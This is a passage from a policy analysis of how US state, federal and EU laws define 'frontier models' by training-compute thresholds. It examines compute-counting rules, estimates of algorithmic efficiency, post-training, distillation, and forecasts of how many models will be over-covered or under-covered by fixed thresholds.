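The order contained two definitions, which *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes in full. The first defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Examples of these tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating cyberattacks. A model still met the definition if it had safeguards against such uses.

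Developers could dispute what counts as a serious risk, so the order added a simpler test for its reporting duties. The test covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. These thresholds were to apply until the Department of Commerce set its own. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had adopted a final definition, but California lawmakers had already used the 10^26 figure.

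California's SB 1047 went through two very different definitions. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The performance criterion would have covered models that became equally capable with less compute. But no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations in 2024, so developers would have had to compare their models with a hypothetical one.

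The final version replaced the capability test with a cost condition. A model had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that compute had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the capability test would have kept the definition from missing cheap but powerful models, while the cost condition would have kept it from covering large runs once compute became cheap.

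The cost condition could have excluded some models immediately, depending on the price a developer assumed. *Legal Considerations* estimated that any run above 10^26 operations would cost more than $100 million at the time. But at Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, a run would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to meet the condition. The bill relied on the developer's reasonable assessment of the cost.

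Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because of how it defined the models it covered. He argued that a law for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but lighter duties.

### The state laws

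California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Unlike the EU, California provides no way to rebut the classification or to designate a model trained with less compute. The law also covers developers that have only started to train a frontier model, so it can apply before release.

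The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and had a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models trained on the outputs of a frontier model, a method called distillation, if the new model's own compute cost was more than $5 million. Amendments in March 2026 removed the $100 million floor and the coverage of distilled models, which brought the definition close to California's. The act takes effect in January 2027.

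Removing the cost floor keeps large training runs in scope even as computation becomes cheaper. The change for distilled models narrows the definition. A model distilled from a frontier model at a cost of $20 million met the original definition, but it meets the amended one only if its training exceeds 10^26 operations.

Illinois enacted its own frontier AI law, SB 315, in July 2026. Two federal drafts, the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, also contain definitions, but as drafts they impose no duties.

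### The $500 million revenue test

The state laws impose their heaviest duties only on large frontier developers. California counts a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include parent companies and subsidiaries, so a small AI laboratory owned by a large corporation counts as large.

All frontier developers in California must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and must notify the state of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and tell the state about their assessments of risks from internal use of their models.

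The revenue test spares companies that might struggle to pay for compliance, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models are. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product on sale could train the world's most capable model and still not count as a large developer. New York's original text would have covered such a company, because it counted developers as large once they had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models.

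Using the previous year's revenue also creates a delay. A developer that earned $400 million in 2025 and $900 million in 2026 would not count as large until January 2027. The best models can improve a great deal during that delay.

The table compares the main definitions, including the two American ones that never took full effect or no longer apply.

| Law | Compute threshold | Further conditions | What follows | Status |
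|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption | General-purpose; developer can rebut, Commission can designate others | Risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 (interim test) | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Reports to the federal government | Signed October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
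| California SB 1047 (final version) | More than 10^26 operations, or at least 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Compute cost above $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, audits | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Foundation model; revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | Model and incident reports; risk framework for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
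| New York RAISE Act (as amended) | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Risk framework, incident reports | In force from January 2027 |

### What counts towards the total

A compute threshold is only as precise as the rules for counting compute. Those rules matter more now that developers use a growing share of compute on reinforcement learning and model-generated data.

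The EU has the most detailed rules on which compute counts. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes all computation meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's guidelines turn this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

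The guidelines also let developers exclude compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and research that only teaches their staff better methods. Developers can leave out the compute for generating publicly accessible synthetic data, because that data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. They can also leave out the compute for training a parent model used in distillation and for training the reward models that grade answers during reinforcement learning.

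California's definition is much shorter. It includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. It doesn't mention synthetic data, reward models or distillation.

A made-up project shows how much this can matter. The amounts are in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Activity | Compute | EU guidelines | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
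| Pretraining | 7.5 | Counts | Counts |
| Updating parameters in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.5 | Counts | Counts |
| Generating attempts for reinforcement learning | 1.0 | Counts under the general rule | Probably counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.5 | Counts | Unclear |
| Training a reward model | 0.3 | Does not count | Unclear |
| Training a parent model for distillation | 20 | Does not count | Unclear |

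Under the EU guidelines, the total is 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, far above the European threshold. In California, two developers with identical projects could in good faith reach different totals. One that leaves out the synthetic data gets 9 × 10^25 and has no frontier model, while one that counts making the data as part of the training run gets 1.05 × 10^26 and does have one.

The longer European rules leave gaps too. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train a reward model but don't mention the compute used to run it, which can be substantial when the model grades millions of attempts. The recital refers to computation before deployment, whereas under the guidelines developers should monitor the total throughout a model's life, including after its release. A developer that releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later uses another 2 × 10^24 to improve it could reasonably be unsure whether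 the model has crossed the threshold.

Even when developers agree on what to include, their estimates can differ. The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If a developer estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. All operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, although low-precision operations use fewer computing resources. The American definitions also count integer operations, which the EU's definition of FLOP excludes.

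### Models built on other models

Counting training compute gets harder when one company builds on another's model. As a guide, the European Commission treats the second company as responsible for the modified model if the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modification exceeds this share and the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the second company takes on the corresponding duties. A company that can't find or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model.

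The European Commission chose a relative test because retraining a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than retraining a small one. It acknowledged that few modifications would meet the test at first.

This rule can leave a model uncovered even though its total compute exceeds the threshold. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and another trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the second company used only 31% as much compute as the first, so it is not responsible for the model under the one-third guide. The first company's own total remains below 10^25.

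Another rule in the guidelines says that if a developer starts a new model from existing parameters, the compute that produced those parameters counts towards the new model's total. Further training of a downloaded model fits this description as well as it fits "modification". A company that considers its product a modified model would conclude that it has no duties, while one that considers it a new model would count 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and notify the Commission.

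California has no one-third rule. If the same project were ten times larger, to match the state's threshold of 10^26 operations, the first company would use 8 × 10^25 operations and the second 2.5 × 10^25, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26. SB 53 adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original training run, so on the most natural reading the second company has a frontier model. The company could argue that the original run was not its own and that the law should count only the compute it used itself, which is a quarter of the threshold.

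## Why does a fixed amount of computing power stop matching a level of capability?

Even if every developer counted training compute the same way, 10^26 FLOP would not correspond to the same capability from one year to the next. Developers keep finding ways to reach a given result with less compute. They have also made large gains through post-training, they let models work longer on hard tasks, and they train small models on the output of large ones. These changes reduce the training compute needed for a given capability, but researchers disagree widely about how fast it is falling.

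### The same result from less compute

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If an older method needed 2 × 10^25 FLOP and a new one needs 10^25, the new one is twice as efficient. The name is a little misleading, because the gain may come from better training data rather than a better algorithm.

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, along with each model's date, number of parameters (N) and number of training tokens (D). They then took Hoffmann's formula for loss and let both inputs become more valuable over time:

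effective parameters = N × e^(a × years)

effective tokens = D × e^(b × years)

A recent model therefore counts as larger than an old one with the same number of parameters. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the compute needed to reach a fixed loss shrinks at the rate a + b. In the best fit, it halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall per year. The 95% interval for the halving time ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from a 6.3-fold to a 1.8-fold fall per year.

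The interval is wide partly because developers increased compute and improved their methods at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The calculation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. One of the paper's researchers later conceded in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this assumption is clearly false, and cited a critic who says the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

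A threefold fall per year has nevertheless become the standard figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares it with a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the threefold figure in *The Price of Progress* (2025). These similar figures support the standard one less than they seem to, because Ho and colleagues estimated the compute needed to train a model, while *The Price of Progress* estimates the cost of running one.

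Newer estimates for training are mostly higher. The central estimates in Epoch AI's February 2026 survey range from about threefold to about twentyfold a year. Its author guesses tenfold a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure. For each of many levels on a capability index, the author found the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, then fit a line through them. The 60× figure is a weighted average across levels, with weights the author chose by judgment.

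Such trend lines are often based on only a few models, so one unusual pair can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI points out that treating this pair as a trend would imply a fivefold efficiency gain every month, or 244-million-fold in a year.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

These estimates all compare models that different developers trained at different times. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models themselves, with and without particular innovations. Most of these innovations improved efficiency less than twofold, and together they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. The estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade.

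Most of the difference could come from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. The main one is the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, which most current language models use. In the experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the scale of 2023 and added the gain from Hoffmann's better balance between parameters and data. In total, they could reconstruct 3,360-fold progress, or about 2.1-fold per year, and these two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

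Their largest model had 29 million parameters, and they projected the results across about five orders of magnitude of compute, which is a very long extrapolation. But if they are right, part of the measured progress came from developers using existing methods to train larger models.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses an example with invented numbers to show why this matters for a legal threshold. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But if the company used its 2026 methods with the old budget of 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods would need only 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain.

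A legislator who worries about the 2025 model needs to know how little compute will be enough to reproduce it, and so needs the lower figure, or one lower still. The compute needed falls tenfold in 1.9 years at a rate of 3.3-fold per year, or in 2.5 years at 2.5-fold per year.

A more recent experiment found an even lower rate, with efficiency improving 1.57-fold per year. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, researchers took one publicly known training recipe and one public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained models on combinations of them using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data contributed about three times as much as better recipes. The researchers tested the models on fairly easy questions and could not include companies' secret methods or gains that appear only in large runs. On the other hand, carefully filtered data may help a small model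 more than a large one.

The low estimates therefore come from controlled experiments at tiny scales, while the high ones come from rough comparisons of real models. A legislator needs to know the rate for training runs of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Only the developers could afford a controlled experiment at that scale.

### From 10^26 to 10^25

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

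years = 1 / log10(r)

The compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about 2.1 years (1 / 0.477) if it falls threefold each year, and in one year if it falls tenfold each year. The table applies the main estimates to a capability that initially takes 10^26 FLOP.

| Estimate | Fall per year | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | 1.57× | 5.1 years | 4.1 × 10^25 |
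| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 3.1 years | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, rounded | 3× | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 1 year | 10^24 |
| MIRI | 60× | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

At every rate in the table, the EU's threshold no longer corresponds to the capability it first captured. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and came out in March 2023. Even at the slowest rate, a developer could match it with less than 4 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2026. At threefold per year, it would take about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, not far above the 10^23 at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

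Researchers disagree about the rate as much as ever. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates in October, most of them for training, but gave the most weight to one for inference. He arrived at about 2.5-fold per year, with a range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. In his model of whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or people, this rate contributed more uncertainty than all other inputs combined.

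### More capability from post-training

In 2025, Epoch AI published an article with writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, arguing that reinforcement learning for reasoning gave far more capability per FLOP than pretraining did. Their main example is o1, which they believe OpenAI built by training GPT-4o further. Scores rose from 48% for GPT-4o to 77% for o1 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. They estimated that the extra training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining.

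By Hoffmann's formula, 10% more pretraining compute would have barely lowered the loss of DeepMind's Chinchilla, by less than 0.004 from about 1.94. But DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone, applied after pretraining, raised R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. This took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

The o1 example somewhat overstates the effect of training, because o1 also writes much longer answers than GPT-4o and so uses more inference compute. The whole gain from early reasoning models on the same two kinds of test was equivalent to about ten times more training compute, according to another estimate in Epoch AI's survey.

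Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 10% for reasoning. The total counted under the law is 2.2 × 10^25, but on these tests the model performs like one trained with 2 × 10^26 by the older method. The added 10% has therefore raised capability as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have under that method, and tenfold is also the gap between the European and American thresholds.

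Both the EU and California count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but they add it to pretraining compute as if every operation were worth the same. Heim and Koessler had recommended leaving post-training out altogether. They knew it could improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, but it took so few operations that including it would barely change the total. They were right about the operations, which is why the total is a poor measure of how much post-training improves a model.

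Developers have since relied heavily on post-training. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, published in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. According to Epoch AI, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year.

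Growth that fast can't continue for long. If reasoning training starts at 10% of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase makes the two equal, and after that it can grow only about as fast as the developer's total compute. As post-training takes a larger share of compute, it also makes up more of the total that the law counts. The mismatch between FLOP and capability was therefore probably growing fastest when reasoning training was new and used little compute. Nobody outside the companies knows how much capability each additional FLOP of reasoning training now adds, although growth in METR's time horizons had not slowed by November 2026.

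### The same model running for longer

A model's capability also depends on how much computation it uses for each task. A model performs about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter for each token, so one with 400 billion active parameters uses about 8 × 10^14 FLOP for a 1,000-token answer. If it were allowed 16 million tokens per task, as METR allowed o3, it could use up to about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or 16,000 times as much.

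That is still about a ten-millionth of the 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP it would take to train such a model on 40 trillion tokens. A user can therefore give the model thousands of times more computation for a hard task and still use very little compared with training. The same amount of training compute can thus correspond to a range of capability levels, depending on how the model runs.

None of the compute thresholds in force counts the computing power used at inference. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that neither the EU's threshold nor the one in the revoked Executive Order 14110 mentions inference, and the definitions in California and New York also refer only to training. He suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 if the model can reason at length or make many attempts. The figures are illustrative, and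 he reports no experiment showing a hundredfold reduction.

Using extra computation to repeat attempts doesn't help a model that never succeeds at a task, and it helps less when nobody can tell which attempt was right.

Falling prices let more people use models heavily. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold per year, so a result that cost $1,000 one year costs $100 to $200 the next. Tools also let people get more out of a model, without adding to its training compute. Epoch AI found that o3 did much better with tools than without them, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes a model a far better programmer by connecting it to other software.

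### Small models that learn from large ones

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Ordinary text shows the student only which word came next. The teacher can provide a probability for every possible next word, which gives the student much more information. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Developers can also use a large model to write training text for a small one. Microsoft used text written by GPT-4o to train phi-4.

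The student's ability depends on the compute used to train the student, train the teacher, and generate the teacher's output. Counting only the student's own training makes it look more efficient than it is.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), one of the largest studies of efficiency, compared 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, fell 50-fold, from about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP for a Google model to about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP for Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

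Nvidia says, however, that it made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining the smaller model to match the original's predictions. The 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP covers only that retraining. By the standard formula, training the original took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the Google model at the start of the comparison.

Whether the 50-fold fall is real depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone without a large model could not have built Minitron with 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, but the owner of a large model can produce small ones with much of its ability using very little additional compute.

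Epoch AI explains that distillation reduces the compute needed for a capability that a larger model already has, but doesn't let developers surpass the best teacher model with little compute. It therefore weakens the link between compute and capability mainly below the frontier.

### The critics and the defenders

Critics conclude from these changes that training compute is a poor basis for law. According to Ansari's summary, Hooker objected that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Ansari himself writes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier.

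In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at the firm Cravath, say they think it highly likely that new model designs will compete with or replace today's leading models and make compute thresholds obsolete. One of their examples is Griffin, a Google DeepMind model that performed about as well as comparable transformers after training on less than a sixth as many tokens.

Supporters of compute thresholds accept that efficiency improves. Heim and Koessler argue that it improves gradually, which leaves regulators time to adjust. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that a capability appears first in the models of a few large developers and spreads to others later, as it gets cheaper. In the meantime, those developers and governments can study it and prepare defences.

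Both replies rely on the fact that the largest developers can use better methods too. If a new technique makes training three times as efficient, companies with 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP both benefit, and the one with more compute still ends up with the better model. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that some gains grow with scale, the larger company benefits more. Griffin's design is a problem for the defenders only if the developers with the most compute can't or won't adopt it.

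The defenders' best evidence comes from the same study that found the 50-fold fall. Mertens and colleagues also examined the best model in each period, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. They attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to training compute, which grew about 5,000-fold between those two models. The compute figures for closed models such as GPT-4.5 are outside estimates and very uncertain, but the pattern remained when the researchers excluded those models.

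Their data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, because the researchers had no figures for inference compute. When they included ten reasoning models, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though compute was still the largest factor. Later evidence is consistent with this. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up without a matching change in compute growth.

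Compute is also a better guide to which models lead when the gaps in compute are large. Mertens and colleagues found that even within one company, after allowing for release dates, the most efficient tenth of models got at least 41 times as much out of their compute as the least efficient tenth. A model that used a thousand times as much compute as another is almost certainly better, but a twofold difference is only weak evidence of which is better. Compute can therefore separate the leading models from the thousands far behind them, but it can't rank the leaders.

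### Finding the leaders or finding the danger

The defenders' reply is about how the largest models compare with others. It doesn't show that a particular amount of compute corresponds to a particular level of danger, and any such correspondence weakens over time.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold per year. Suppose this growth continues, algorithmic efficiency improves threefold per year, and the first dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train, which is also the size of the largest run at that time.

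| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^28 |
| Fixed threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Compute needed for the same danger | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

After two years, the largest training run uses 25 times as much computing power as the fixed threshold, and a dangerous model can be built with a ninth of the threshold amount. A threshold meant to identify the leading models would have to rise fivefold each year, while one meant to identify dangerous models would have to fall to a third of its previous level. After three years, these two thresholds should differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

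Heim and Koessler write that it isn't obvious whether a threshold should rise or fall. They argue that efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, while the growing number of small developers it would cover is a reason to raise it. The choice is much clearer once a legislator decides what the threshold is for. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, so its threshold should rise as those models advance. The main definition in Executive Order 14110 concerned specific dangerous abilities, and a threshold meant to identify those would have to fall, unless society's defences improved enough to make those abilities less dangerous.

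A falling threshold eventually stops being practical. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if people could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip. An Nvidia A100 data-centre chip performs about 4 × 10^21 FLOP in a year at 40% of its top speed. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold each year, one A100 could train a model with a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today in a year of running after about nine years of such progress. If it falls tenfold each year, that point would arrive in a little over four years. Ho and colleagues caution against such projections because they found no compelling evidence that today's methods let very small models match much larger ones.

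The cost advantage would disappear much sooner. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million. If the cost of reaching the same capability fell threefold each year, it would be about $2.6 million after three years. A threshold lowered to match would then cover many of the developers that legislators had meant to spare by using compute.

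## Do fixed thresholds end up covering too many models or too few?

Fixed thresholds do both, often in the same year. As training runs grow, more models exceed any fixed threshold, including many that are far behind the frontier. Meanwhile, better methods let some leading models stay below it. One forecast puts 45 to 148 models above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. Yet in December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

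A rule is over-inclusive if it covers cases its makers did not mean to cover, and under-inclusive if it misses cases they meant to cover. Models differ so much in efficiency that a single compute threshold easily makes both errors. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency even within one company. At that ratio, an efficient model trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP could match an inefficient one trained with slightly more than 10^26. Both the EU and California would cover the inefficient model, but neither would cover the efficient one unless the European Commission designated it.

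### How many models will exceed the thresholds?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models above each threshold up to 2028. They fitted their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes models that are, for example, very widely cited, expensive to train or the best on a recognised benchmark. They left out 2024 because the database takes some months to add new releases.

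Their method starts with all the computation that the world will use for AI and then divides it up. They took two estimates of how fast this total grows, 6.3-fold and 3.4-fold per year, from different sources. They gave the lower estimate three times as much weight, which they acknowledge is subjective, and got growth of about 4.1-fold per year. They assumed that training released models would take 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in the following two years, with the rest going to inference and experiments.

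Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In the historical data, a group of models ten times as large as another received roughly ten times as much compute in total. In 2023, for example, about 90% of the compute for released models went to those within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. Kumar and Manning also had to assume what share of a year's training compute the largest run takes. That share was 46% in 2020, the year of GPT-3, and 15% in 2022. They expected more companies to train at the largest scale in future, which would lower the share.

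A simplified version of this method gives a short formula:

new models above the threshold in a year ≈ (1 / s) × ln(M / T)

M is the compute of the year's largest training run, T is the threshold, and s is the largest run's share of the year's training compute. The table assumes that s is 20% and that M grows fourfold each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run, as a multiple of the fixed threshold | 10 | 40 | 160 |
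| New models above the fixed threshold | 12 | 18 | 25 |
| Total above it since the start of year 1 | 12 | 30 | 55 |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest run | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The number of new models above a fixed threshold grows each year, because the range between the threshold and the largest training run keeps widening. Kumar and Manning's full forecast shows the same pattern. By the end of 2028, they expect a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 FLOP (90% interval 45 to 148). By contrast, the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run stays at a median of 14 to 16 per year.

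In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded the American threshold of 10^26, according to the Epoch AI estimates that Kumar and Manning cite. The median forecast therefore implies that in under four years, the number of models will grow more than fivefold above the European threshold and about fortyfold above the American one. Thirty models was already a sizeable group, given that the EU chose its threshold when only a handful of companies were developing models of that kind.

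Epoch AI expects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. A constant growth rate between those figures would give 56 to 106 models at the end of 2028, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year. This range fits Kumar and Manning's forecast, but the agreement is weak evidence because both rely on Epoch AI's data.

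The law could cover more or fewer models than forecast. The database leaves out models that aren't notable, so the forecast is probably too low, especially for models far below the frontier. By 2028, many models just above 10^25 FLOP will be that far behind. The forecast also leaves out companies that modify an existing model, which may acquire duties too. Other factors could make the forecast too high. It counts models released only in China, as well as image and video generators that may not be general-purpose. Developers might also release fewer large models in a market where doing so brings extra duties.

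### What does coverage cost a developer?

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, calls over-inclusion "a compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. The size of this burden depends on the law.

California's requirements for covered developers are fairly light. Large frontier developers must review their risk framework at least once a year and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). All frontier developers must provide a report with each new frontier model and report any critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

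A California State Assembly analysis calls the approach "very light-touch". Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, add that companies can fill in the requirements as they establish best practices, so a developer has some control over its costs. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

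Much of this work also depends far more on the number of companies than on the number of models. A developer with five frontier models writes one framework and five release reports. If the 81 models in the median forecast came from 20 companies, California would receive 20 frameworks, and most of the companies would already have staff and procedures in place by the time they released their next model.

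Covering an old model burdens its developer even less. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 FLOP, according to Maldonado. Newer models have long since overtaken it, but it will meet California's definition as long as the threshold stays the same. This hardly matters in practice, because a developer owes a release report only for a new or substantially modified model.

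Coverage costs developers more in Europe than in California, because they have to repeat much of the work on evaluation, risk reduction and security for each systemic-risk model. The maximum fine is also much larger. For a company with $500 million in turnover, a 3% fine would be $15 million, fifteen times California's maximum for one violation.

A fixed compliance cost is a heavier burden on a smaller project. If compliance costs $1 million per model, it adds about 1.4% to the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for chip rental in a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but 14% to the $7 million for a run of 10^25. A lower threshold therefore brings in developers for whom the fixed costs of compliance are a larger part of the budget.

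The EU's right of rebuttal is meant to help such developers, but a company gains only if preparing the evidence costs less than the duties it would remove, and those duties continue in the meantime. The right is most valuable to a company whose only covered model is mediocre. A company with several systemic-risk models gains little by having one reclassified, because it needs most of the staff and procedures for the others anyway.

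Over-inclusion also burdens the regulator. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. That would be about three people per model if the rules covered 30 models, but only about three for every five models if they covered 165. Developers will have withdrawn some of the older models by 2028, which would ease the pressure, but staff who have to read reports on models well behind the frontier have less time for the few that might be dangerous. Maldonado also objects that a broad category blurs the distinction between frontier models and other capable AI systems, which weakens the case for treating frontier models as exceptional.

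### Frontier models below 10^26

The clearest evidence that fixed thresholds cover too few models comes from a developer. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much computation the company needs to train its models. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some took much less. He attributed many of the recent gains to better algorithms. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes post-training.

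Anthropic had already told Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал reported in *Anthropic створила ШІ, який "вміє думати" у рази дешевше за конкурентів*. Mollick relayed this and added that future models would be much larger. Almost two years later, most new Claude models were still below the threshold.

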